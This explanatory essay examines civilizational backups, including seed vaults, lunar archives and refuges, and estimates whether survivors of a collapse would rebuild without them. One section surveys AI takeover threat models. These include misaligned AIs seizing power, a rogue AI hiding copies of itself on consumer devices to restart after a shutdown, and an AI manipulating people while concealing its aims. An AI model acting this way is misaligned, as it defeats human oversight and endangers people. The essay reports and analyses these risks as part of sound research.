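# What backups of civilization should preserve, and what they are worth

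## What a backup of civilization is and who might use it

A backup of civilization is a store of living material, knowledge or tools that people keep so that someone can use it after the original is gone. The best-known example is a vault of crop seeds in the Norwegian Arctic. Others include microscopic text on metal discs, ceramic tablets in a salt mine, and a library that crashed on the Moon. The builders have different disasters in mind, and often different readers, but they share the worry that a disaster large enough to stop industry and trade everywhere could also destroy things that the survivors would need and could not soon make again.

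Some of those things took a very long time to make. Farmers bred today's wheat and maize over thousands of years, and a community that loses the last seed of a variety cannot breed it back in a lifetime. Others are recent and fragile. *Building sanctuaries to increase civilization's resilience* (Haqq-Misra, 2014) points out that a large fraction of current scientific and creative output exists only in digital form. Without electricity and working computers, survivors could not read any of it, even if every hard drive were intact.

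### Collapse, recovery and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks its main systems worldwide. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022), for example, uses a broader definition, which covers any risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A deep worldwide recession might meet that definition, even though people would not need a seed vault to recover from it.

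Collapse is the loss of industry, states and long-distance trade across most of the world, with some people surviving. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not a collapse if governments, ports and power stations kept working. Usage of this term also varies. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, has a reference entry called *Civilizational collapse* whose definition requires only a drastic and lasting fall in population.

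Recovery is the return of an industrial society with modern science after a collapse. It need not bring back the old borders, currencies or companies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree on that point, but they ask only whether people keep or can restore enough capacity for "a viable human future". Their standard is harder to apply, because two judges could disagree about whether a world of healthy farming villages was viable, even though both could check whether it had steel, electricity and laboratories.

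An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes extinction from unrecoverable collapse and from unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization stays intact but in a terrible form. A backup is most relevant to collapse, because the survivors may lack the kind of thing it can hold. After extinction, no human is left to open it. One of the questions in Edge's *The Last Question* is how to "rebuild an advanced civilization after a catastrophic human extinction event", which conflates extinction with a collapse that leaves survivors, two cases that a planner has to distinguish. In a permanent dystopia, the libraries and seed collections may be intact, and the problem is who controls them.

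According to EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse counts as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. Nobody living through a collapse could know whether it would be permanent, but a planner can try to estimate how much a backup would change the probability of that. If, for illustration, survivors would recover without help from 95 out of 100 collapses, even a perfect backup could avert an existential catastrophe in at most five. In the other 95, it might speed up recovery, perhaps by generations. That would matter enormously to the people waiting, but it is a different benefit and needs a different argument. A backup's counterfactual value is the difference it makes compared with what would happen without it, and most disagreement about backups is about how large that value is.

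In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) list preventing extinction and preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilization as separate candidates for what people should work on first. There is not much evidence for choosing between them. Baum and colleagues found that earlier writers had argued for one or the other, generally without careful empirical study of how events would unfold over the long term.

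### What a backup can hold

Living material means seeds, spores, tissue, and frozen sperm, eggs or embryos. It is valuable because it is alive, or at least able to grow, so its keeper has to maintain the right conditions without a break, and nobody can recreate a variety once the last sample dies. Recorded knowledge means text, images and data. It is far easier to copy and takes up little room. Ezell and colleagues estimate that there are about 30 million books in the world, which at two megabytes each would take up some 60 terabytes.

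A backup can also include working tools or people with practical skills. Haqq-Misra would include tools, instruments, food and shelter alongside the documents. Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) examined a more demanding idea, well-stocked shelters with a permanent staff trained to rebuild. Such a shelter is a refuge, a place prepared so that a group of people can survive a catastrophe and help with recovery. A refuge and a store can share a building. Beckstead mentions a private shelter company, Vivos, that planned to keep sperm and eggs on site as well as a year's food.

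The case for including people in a backup rests on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) uses the example of a bicycle. A reader can learn from a page that an object is a bicycle and still be unable to ride it. Welding, surgery and seed selection presumably also depend to some degree on tacit knowledge, which a library cannot supply.

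Several proposals include "genetic information", meaning DNA sequences in digital form. These sequences are recorded knowledge and should not be confused with seeds, which a hungry farmer could plant. Turning a sequence into a plant or an animal would require a very advanced laboratory, and even that might not be enough. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) notes that nobody knows whether the existing human genome data would suffice to produce a human being, because the data may contain errors and leave out important cell structures.

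### Who might use it

The most obvious users are the survivors, in the years and decades after a collapse. They speak the language of the documents, remember what a refrigerator was for, and can salvage what is left of the industrial world.

Their descendants, centuries or millennia later, would have none of those advantages. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a new technological civilization of human descent would most likely appear on the order of 10,000 years from now. It could well appear sooner. *How long until recovery after collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, draws on population declines in early societies, most of which took 100 to 500 years to recover from. But those declines were regional, so they are an uncertain guide to recovery from a worldwide one.

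The most remote possible user is a successor civilization, a technological society of another species that might arise on Earth long after human extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger place it roughly 100 million years away, in a quite different animal lineage. They consider an earlier date less likely because it would take a catastrophe that killed every human but spared the other great apes. Complex life may have another 600 million years on Earth, roughly the time since most groups of animals first appeared. That leaves enough time for such a species to evolve, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

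Baum and colleagues count any civilization that traces back to the present human population as human civilization, which would include the farmers' descendants but not the successor species. A backup left for that species would therefore restore human civilization only if the species chose to act. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that it would recreate humans from preserved DNA, partly out of gratitude for a warning about how humanity died. This is the only way a backup could address extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that the species might keep the data and leave humans extinct.

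The intended user determines most of the practical choices in making a backup. A soap-making manual for survivors, for example, needs only a few printed pages explaining how to leach wood ash with water to get lye, boil the lye with fat, and keep it away from the eyes. The pages can use local words and ordinary measures, and suggest which scrap containers will withstand the lye. Paper is good enough, and every village should have a copy on a shelf, because people who have to walk can't reach one a thousand kilometres away.

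The same pages would not work for a reader a thousand years later. The language would have changed, nobody would know how much a litre was, and the paper would probably have rotted. The manual would need drawings of each step, a measure the reader could reconstruct (such as a line of stated length on the page), and some explanation of why washing prevents disease. It would also need a more durable material, such as fired clay or etched metal, and a marker that people would still notice after the nearby town had vanished.

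The soap recipe has almost no practical use for another species, whose members may not have skin that soap would suit. They might be interested in its evidence about human bodies and human chemistry, but they would first have to learn to read from the document itself. The carrier also has to last 100 million years, which is the main reason people propose storing a backup on the Moon.

Ezell and colleagues also propose a backup on the Moon for a different kind of reader, human settlers already living there when disaster strikes Earth. The settlers could maintain and replace the equipment, so the backup wouldn't need a medium that lasts a million years or have to explain its contents to strangers. But the plan depends on a self-sustaining lunar settlement, and none exists.

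### A short history

Institutions were saving seeds long before anyone spoke of backing up civilization. The Bureau of Applied Botany opened in St Petersburg in 1894, according to *VIR*, a history of the institute that grew out of it. Its most famous botanist, Nikolai Vavilov, gathered seeds from 64 countries for breeders to use against famine. Popular Science's *The seed vaults that could save humanity* reports that nine scientists starved to death protecting the collection during the siege of Leningrad. Crop Trust's *Nikolai Vavilov* (2024) calls him the "father of genebanks", institutions that store, test and regrow seeds or other genetic material of crops. The first facility for long-term seed storage opened in 1958 at Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Seed Collection and Plant Genetic Diversity, 1900-1979*. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway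 completed in 2008, holds duplicates from genebanks around the world.

Archives of knowledge have a shorter history. The Long Now Foundation, an American organization that promotes long-term thinking, made the Rosetta Disk, a metal disc with thousands of pages readable through a microscope.

In 2007 a student team at the International Space University's summer session produced *Phoenix*, a study of a lunar archive. *Lunar Biological and Social Archive* (Burke 2007) describes the assignment, which was to design a robust, retrievable archive with storage on both the Moon and the Earth, and to define the contents essential for immediate survival and for longer-term recovery. That division is still useful because it makes designers consider both what a survivor needs this winter and what a society needs in fifty years. Haqq-Misra reports that the students also took up problems that engineering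 cannot solve, including how to identify the most critical information and how to ensure that survivors use it wisely. Burke called the work "the first professional treatment" of a problem that had belonged mainly to speculative fiction. This is a little generous, since Robert Shapiro and others had been running the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which campaigned for a permanently inhabited refuge on the Moon, since 2000.

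In the *Phoenix* design, the lunar archive would send data back to terminals on Earth after a catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger criticize a similar scheme by Shapiro, arguing that if radio receivers on Earth survive, people could have stored the data beside them. They add that no active transmitter built with current technology would last more than several hundred years. Their first point seems right for a single site, but a distant copy could still replace data that was lost while the receivers survived.

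Such projects have also tended to miss their target dates. *Experts prepare for lunar 'Doomsday Ark'* (United Press International, 2008) described a vault of hard discs holding DNA information and instructions for growing crops and making metal. Scientists expected to install it by 2020 at the latest, but they did not. The Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit, got an archive to the Moon in 2019, though the lander carrying it crashed. In 2021, a University of Arizona team proposed a solar-powered lunar ark for frozen samples from 6.7 million species, according to *Engineers Propose Solar-Powered Lunar Ark as 'Global Insurance Policy'* (Dieckman, 2021).

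### What advocates claim

The Arch Mission Foundation makes the boldest case for backups, claiming on its website that if a global catastrophe happened today, "most of our collective knowledge would be gone within a decade" and rebuilding would take centuries. Haqq-Misra is more conditional, writing that if both the knowledge and the ability to recover disappeared, "humanity would have little hope of rebuilding civilization", at least in good time. Ezell and colleagues also expect a moral benefit. They write that survivors and later generations with a record of how the disaster came about "would have a deeper concern for existential and catastrophic risks" than people have now. These are all predictions, and none of the sources offers measurements to support them.

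Blanco and colleagues come closest to quantifying the idea. Haqq-Misra is an author of both their paper and the 2014 appeal. They describe "recovery kits" of essential knowledge as "a form of civilizational insurance" and simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In one, a civilization starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it runs out after about 615 years. It lies dormant for 70 years, restarts with 35 per cent of the original stock, and runs out again about 215 years later. Averaged over many runs with slightly different inputs, it is active 87 per cent of the time. Across the futures in which collapse occurs, the share of resources restored afterwards is one of the two settings that most affect the results. Blanco and colleagues take this as support for recovery kits and seed vaults.

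The inference is weak for knowledge. In the equations, the restored share applies to the stock of resources, and the level of technology does not affect when a civilization collapses or restarts, so it is unsurprising that the fraction of technology surviving a collapse made almost no difference. Every simulated civilization also restarts after a set delay, so the model cannot produce permanent collapse, the main outcome a backup is supposed to prevent. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the settings for collapse and recovery rather than deriving them from observation.

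Beckstead's analysis of refuges suggests a better way to test the claims made for backups. In this analysis, a refuge is useful only if a global catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when those outside could not do so alone. A store of seeds or books depends on the same conditions, but somebody must also find it and make sense of it, which is much less of a problem for a staffed refuge. Ezell and colleagues warn that survivors who have never heard of a backup may not find it for a long time, and Blanco and colleagues warn that those who do find it may not understand it immediately, or ever.

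## Which catastrophes a backup could help with

Beckstead's test for a refuge has three conditions: a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help recovery in a way that others could not. Beckstead took catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed and asked whether the second and third conditions would hold if each one happened, without estimating how likely any of them was.

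### How Beckstead sorts catastrophes

Some catastrophes would kill the people in the refuge too. Beckstead calls these "overkill" and includes runaway AI and alien invasion, because a very powerful hostile force could easily kill any survivors. The class also includes self-copying nanomachines that eat the biosphere, and physics accidents such as the creation of a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

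Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage to require a backup of civilization. The economist Robin Hanson had listed them as threats, assuming that earthquakes follow a power law, a statistical pattern in which larger events are rarer but never impossible. Beckstead replies that rock breaks before it can store the energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and did not threaten global civilization.

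Refuges are unsuited to climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space) for another reason. Refuges are places to wait until conditions improve, and these catastrophes would damage the environment permanently or for a very long time.

Advocates of refuges have put much of their hope in a small group surviving a period of intense destruction that kills everyone else. Beckstead found only two catastrophes that might fit. One is a pandemic engineered to kill all humans, though it would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to scatter radioactive cobalt-60. The isotope's radioactivity halves every 5.26 years, so it would take about 52 years to fall to a thousandth of its original level, while shelters rarely hold more than a year's food. But there is no public record of anyone building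 such a bomb, and it probably could not spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone. Ordinary nuclear war does not fit, because it would fall far short of extinction. A 1979 US government study estimated that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians in the first 30 days.

Nuclear war, large asteroids and supervolcanoes can all cause a global food crisis by putting enough soot or dust into the atmosphere to cut harvests around the world. Beckstead doubts that this would cause extinction, since human ancestors lived through many supervolcanic eruptions. A refuge would add little to the world's food, because grain stores, livestock and fisheries would hold far more. It could make a difference if there was enough food for some people but not for all, and the refuge was so secret or remote that nobody could make its occupants share. An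 armed group that seized a grain elevator might survive in the same way.

The last class is social collapse, perhaps after a terrible pandemic or war. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive, with most houses, farms and mines intact. The refuge would hold a tiny share of the remaining people, food and skills. Its advantage would be coordination, because its occupants would be trained, supplied and in one place while other survivors were scattered. Beckstead considers food crises and social collapse the most promising cases for a refuge, but is "somewhat doubtful" that it would be crucial even in these cases.

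### The case for isolated refuges

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra are more hopeful in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), published in the same volume of *Futures*. They concentrate on what would make a refuge succeed. Their "gold standard" is surface-independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. This would protect the occupants from the catastrophe and from dangerous outsiders afterwards. The refuge would also be secret and self-sufficient, and it would be continuously occupied because a catastrophe might come without warning. They would stock it with seeds, tools and libraries, so it would contain a backup.

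Such a refuge would be difficult to run. The occupants might have to eat chemically synthesized food, and an underground refuge would overheat unless it could release its waste heat into groundwater or ice. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra suggest cutting the cost of a refuge in space by adding it to a mission that would fly anyway.

Their design deals better with Beckstead's second condition than with the third. Isolation and secrecy would help in a food crisis, for the reason Beckstead gives, but in most scenarios many people outside would survive too. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, reply to Beckstead that even a one per cent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering, especially as nobody yet has a useful idea of the size of some of the bigger risks, such as unsafe AI. They also report the philosopher Karim Jebari's suggestion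 that refuges could pass on culture and serve as gathering points even if many people survived elsewhere, which addresses the third condition. The one per cent is only an assumption, and whether such an increase justifies a refuge depends on what else the money could buy.

Baum's later work weakens the case for extreme isolation. Baum and Vanessa Adams studied how China and Western Australia served as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19 and concluded that a refuge may not need to be remote (Society for Risk Analysis, *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?*, 2022). COVID-19 was much less deadly than the pandemics at issue here, but if a whole country kept a worse disease out, its universities, libraries and farms would keep working, and survivors elsewhere could learn from them.

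*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that a refuge in space must protect against a specific threat better than protected sites on Earth could. Those sites would still have normal gravity, air pressure and accessible water. A war could also stop the launches that a space refuge depended on.

### The same test for stored things

Seeds and books need no dinner, so the conditions change when the refuge contains things instead of people. Given that a catastrophe has happened, a stored item makes a difference only if:

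1. someone survives who could use it;
2. no other usable copy remains within the survivors' reach; and
3. the survivors can find the backup, get to it and use what it holds.

The second condition applies differently to a store than to a refuge. A refuge would have only a small share of the world's food and skills, but a vault might have the only remaining sample of one wheat variety alongside another that thousands of farmers still grow. The same vault can meet the condition for one item and not for another, so a planner has to apply it to each item separately.

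How much a backup helps depends heavily on how many other copies exist. Suppose a catastrophe has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying any given copy of a book, independently of the others. With ten copies, the chance of losing them all is 99 per cent. With 10,000, it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000, so a backup of a common textbook would be almost pointless. But real losses are often linked. If nobody can power a computer, 10,000 digital copies all become useless at once, so they count as one copy.

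For one item in one catastrophe, the chance that the backup matters is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. With invented values of 95, 5 and 20 per cent, the result is just under one per cent. The second and third chances must be conditional because meeting one condition can make another less likely. A catastrophe that destroyed every other copy of something would probably leave few survivors, and they might be unable to travel to a vault.

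For a severe case of each catastrophe, the answers are roughly these:

| Catastrophe | Does anyone survive? | What might have no other copy? | Can survivors reach and use a backup? | Where a backup helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Almost certainly | Seeds and breeding animals that hungry people eat; rare collections in bombed cities | If it is close by, since long-distance transport may have stopped | Seeds |
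| Engineered pandemic | Probably, at least in isolated places | Skills that few people had; frozen collections with no staff | Roads and buildings remain, but there may be too few people to use advanced knowledge | Practical instructions |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Very probably, unless the asteroid is exceptionally large | Seeds and breeding animals, as after nuclear war | Yes, though planting may have to wait for sunlight | Seeds |
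| Long worldwide loss of electricity | Yes | Anything that exists only in digital form | Only if it works without a computer | Printed technical knowledge |
| Hostile AI in control of the world | Uncertain | Possibly a great deal | Only if the AI lets them | Almost nowhere |
| Gradual loss of control to AI | Yes | Very little at first | Yes, but they have no need of it | Only if a collapse follows |

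Food crises threaten seeds in particular because people can eat them. Botanists in Leningrad starved rather than eat their seed collection, but a planner should not expect every village to do the same. Even if a vault kept seeds safe through a nuclear winter, survivors would have to feed themselves by other means for years before the seeds were much use to them.

Damage would also differ from place to place. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn et al., 2026) reviews which locations are most resilient to catastrophes such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. If one region kept its industry and genebanks, humanity as a whole would not need the backup. Survivors elsewhere might still need it if no ships were running, which is why the second condition refers to copies within reach.

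### A hostile AI that outmatches humanity

A backup would help least against an AI that has taken control of the world. Such an AI could find a vault at least as easily as the survivors could, or it could leave the vault alone and outlast them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that seriously violate their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, with around a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The largest danger is a side effect of industry under AI control, which might grow so fast that it boiled the oceans or consumed the biosphere for energy and materials. Keeping humans alive through this would probably delay the growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach,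 so even a slight wish to spare people might be enough. On this account, survival depends mainly on what the AIs want, which a store of seeds would not change.

Greenblatt's numbers imply a 75 per cent chance that somebody survives, but the survivors would not control their own world. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, discusses the argument that an AI might ignore remote groups because they posed no threat, at least until they began to rebuild civilization. Since a backup is meant to help survivors rebuild, using it could get them killed. Storing an archive on the Moon instead of in Norway would not protect it from an expanding AI, which the explainer says might eventually cover the Earth with infrastructure or take planets apart for raw materials.

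In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the likely death toll. Levin expects people to resist, and so thinks either relatively few would die or nearly everyone would. Levin gives only an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity. Most scenarios in which a backup could help lie in that range, because a backup is useful only if destruction is widespread and a fair number of people survive. All these figures are personal guesses about an event with no precedent. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

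A backup could still matter if the AI did a great deal of damage and then failed. Greenblatt points out that unsuccessful takeover attempts might kill many people. Turchin and Green imagine an army of drones that receives a wrong command or is infected by a computer virus, and attacks people indiscriminately until it runs out of fuel or ammunition. People on islands without robots might survive. Turchin and Green also suggest that even a hostile AI might decide that small, remote groups would take too many resources to hunt down, though they warn that this could change.

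The AI might also depend on the society it was destroying. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would have to make extinction its goal, control the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human support. An AI that lacked only the last might cause the power stations it ran on to fail. The survivors would then face an ordinary collapse, with no AI to stop them from opening the vault.

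### A pandemic or war that AI makes worse

AI could also make familiar catastrophes more likely or more severe. A backup is much more likely to help in these cases, because the survivors would face the same kind of world as after any other pandemic or war, with no superior opponent in control.

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They judged that the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely not cause extinction, because people are too dispersed and there are too few weapons to irradiate all the usable farmland. Pandemics worried them more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination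 of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. Communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle to extinction.

In one of their scenarios, an AI secretly arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of exceptionally strong greenhouse gases, which could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. However well people had protected the seeds, the first condition would then fail, because nobody would be left to use them.

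The 99.99 per cent pandemic is a more interesting case for a planner, because it would destroy skills while leaving libraries intact. Suppose that 5,000 people in the world know how to make some essential machine part, and that one person in 10,000 survives, at random. The chance that all the specialists die is then about 60 per cent. The real odds might be worse, since survivors would disproportionately come from isolated communities, where few such specialists live. A backup could help by recording procedures that experts normally learn from one another and seldom write down. It would not replace the know-how they gain through practice, and a small, scattered population might have no use for the part anyway.

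Stored material could help less while the disease was still spreading. For that stage, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, proposes "countermeasures refuges", which are secure facilities where scientists could develop medical treatments in relative safety. It lists these separately from refuges that protect people, information and materials for rebuilding. Planners should also separate the two purposes, because developing treatments requires a staffed laboratory.

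RAND researchers have examined several ways AI could contribute to war, including decision-support tools that give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice. They conclude that these are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence, human oversight and leaders' habit of managing crises would still act as restraints. If such a war happened anyway, a backup would be about as useful as after any nuclear war. AI would have changed the probability of needing the backup, and perhaps the amount of warning.

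### Destruction or shutdown of digital infrastructure

An AI emergency could deprive people of computers and electricity without killing most of them at first. The AI might do the damage, or governments might do it to stop the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In serious cases, authorities would shut down data centres and cut networks. In the most extreme cases, they would also turn off power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher expects that this last step would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Losing digital systems for just a few days could break supply chains.

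Turning everything back on might not be safe. A rogue AI could hide copies of itself on consumer devices, set to restart when news reports indicated the emergency was ending. Gruetzemacher notes that the surest protection would be to leave some systems off indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment, though people would probably do so only after near-existential damage.

This could meet the second condition in an unusual way. People might be afraid to connect a library's hard drives even if all of them were undamaged. A human-readable record, meaning text or images that a person can read without a computer, would avoid this problem. The most useful contents would probably be routine local information, such as diagrams of the town's water system, instructions for restarting a power station, and a hospital's drug doses. Much of this information changes, so someone would have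 to keep printing new copies. An archive designed to last a thousand years would be poorly suited to an emergency that might last weeks or months.

Such preparations might be valuable even if nobody used them. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they expect society to survive it, and that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. A backup that helps only after a collapse has no comparable benefit beforehand. The argument applies only partly to archives, because Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medical supplies and robust power systems. Printed manuals could support those preparations, but working equipment, such as pumps for a city without water, would have to come first.

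### Gradual loss of control without collapse

People might also lose control while everything seemed to be going well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI does more and more of the work and decision-making. Humans might keep a lot of wealth through investments or government payments, and output might grow rapidly. But an increasing share of activity would serve purposes unrelated to human needs, until people could no longer direct the economy towards what they wanted.

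A backup would do almost nothing for people who have lost their influence but are still alive, with their books and seeds intact, because influence can't be copied and stored. Beckstead left slow changes, such as the rise of a totalitarian regime, out of the analysis for a similar reason, judging that refuges would be of limited use against them.

The situation would change if the AI-run economy later broke down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses a scenario in which advanced AI gradually erodes major economic and political systems, leaving society less resilient and more likely to collapse. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that people would lose their survival skills and their control over infrastructure after long dependence on AI. If both happened, the survivors would be worse prepared than people today. A backup made while humans still ran hospitals and farms could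 then be more valuable than the same backup would be now, provided people could interpret it without an AI.

A backup might also be useful without a collapse, though the argument for this is weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may keep the right to decide, workable replacements for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Well-tested instructions for running essential services without AI might help keep such replacements available. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that people never challenge the AI systems. If people did challenge them, they would have to be able to run a power grid or a hospital themselves, and a manual would not be enough if nobody had practised for a generation.

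## Whether survivors would rebuild without a backup

How much a backup adds depends on how far survivors would get without one. A vault of manuals might save them a few decades if they could rebuild steelworks and universities within two centuries from scrap metal and library books. But if they would otherwise farm by hand until a natural disaster killed them all, the vault could determine whether humanity has a long future.

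*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* points out that "likelihood of recovery" is a vague phrase, because people may be likely to recover some things from some kinds of collapse and unlikely to recover others. Survivors would face different problems after a war that burned the cities than after a pandemic that left them standing.

Few people have studied the question. According to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, no university has a department for it, and governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may no longer exist. The few specialists also rely on one another. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild industry from scratch, supervised Rodriguez's work. She also drew heavily on conversations with Haydn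 Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of case studies. Agreement within this group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Whether anyone would be left to rebuild

In 2020 Rodriguez examined whether a collapse could lead to human extinction within about a generation, using three imagined catastrophes.

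| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

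In the mildest case, there might be no worldwide collapse. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought food, water and power systems were exceedingly unlikely to fail everywhere at once, though some, including Dartnell, expected collapse even in this case.

If the systems did fail everywhere, survivors could live on leftover supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to feed themselves. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people already feed themselves by subsistence farming, and that even if most of them lost their land or tools, more than 50 million would probably still have what they needed. The history of exploration is less encouraging for people without these skills. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 men were fit and well equipped, but they slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

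The main reason for optimism is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group died out would be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, it would be 45 per cent, but it is hard to see why such large groups would die out so often. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if they are linked. A long nuclear winter, for example, could ruin harvests for many groups in the same year.

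Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors. Above that range, humanity would probably survive the first generation, but it is less clear what their descendants could build.

### What survivors would inherit

Rodriguez took up that question in a draft written in 2019 and 2020. It was posted more than two years later, with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. Rodriguez makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering.

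Even so, survivors would be surrounded by useful things. Some iron and steel would last for thousands of years, and reinforced concrete for several hundred. People could melt down scrap for a long time before they needed to smelt ore. Some salvaged objects would spare them generations of invention. Craftsmen took 200 to 300 years to develop the first precise metal screw threads, but anyone who found a long lead screw in an abandoned workshop could use it to make many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, although survivors might not have a machinist's training.

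Survivors would have books too. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, around 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have extremely dry regions, where books can last for centuries. Rodriguez thinks survivors could relearn germ theory, crop rotation and basic physics and chemistry from books, and more likely than not a good deal of advanced science. They would find it much harder to recover the tacit knowledge of a surgeon or a laboratory scientist, especially while the population was small enough for skills to fade between generations.

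After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, who had watched the first nuclear test in 1945, asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the printed record of civilization and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or about 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because they thought enough books would probably survive anyway in university towns that no one would bomb. That was a sensible judgement for printed books and the weapons of the 1940s.

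People may not know how to copy the durable things they inherit. For centuries Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings, including the Pantheon, without being able to make anything like them. Rodriguez responds that modern civilization, unlike Rome, would leave behind millions of libraries.

### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez began estimating how long recovery would take by looking at history. People began farming independently in several parts of the world once the climate stabilized after the last glacial period, so Rodriguez expects survivors to farm again, perhaps within years. Industrialization is harder to judge because it has started only once.

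Rodriguez treats the conditions for an industrial revolution as arising at random, with the same chance each year. The best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years after the start of farming, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. A more pessimistic version assumes that only one in ten reruns of history would have produced an industrial revolution as early as Britain's, which raises the average wait to 90,000 years.

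Survivors would not be starting from the same position as the first farmers, so Rodriguez adjusts these figures for what would have changed:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, set against depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in surviving books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
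| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the two average waits by 3 to 90 gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, the entry Rodriguez calls "very speculative". Without it, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the original industrialization, so it could be slower. Books contribute surprisingly little. If all the libraries in the world make recovery at most twice as fast, an archive holding a small part of their contents could hardly do better.

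Rodriguez puts the chance that humanity would recover at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. This is the chance that recovery would happen before natural extinction. If recovery takes T years on average and extinction E years, recovery comes first with a probability of about E/(E + T). The genus *Homo* has existed long enough to suggest that E is at least 870,000 years. If industry took 300,000 years to return, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* took to develop it, the chance would be 74 per cent. Rodriguez estimates much shorter recovery times, which give a chance of 97 per cent or more.

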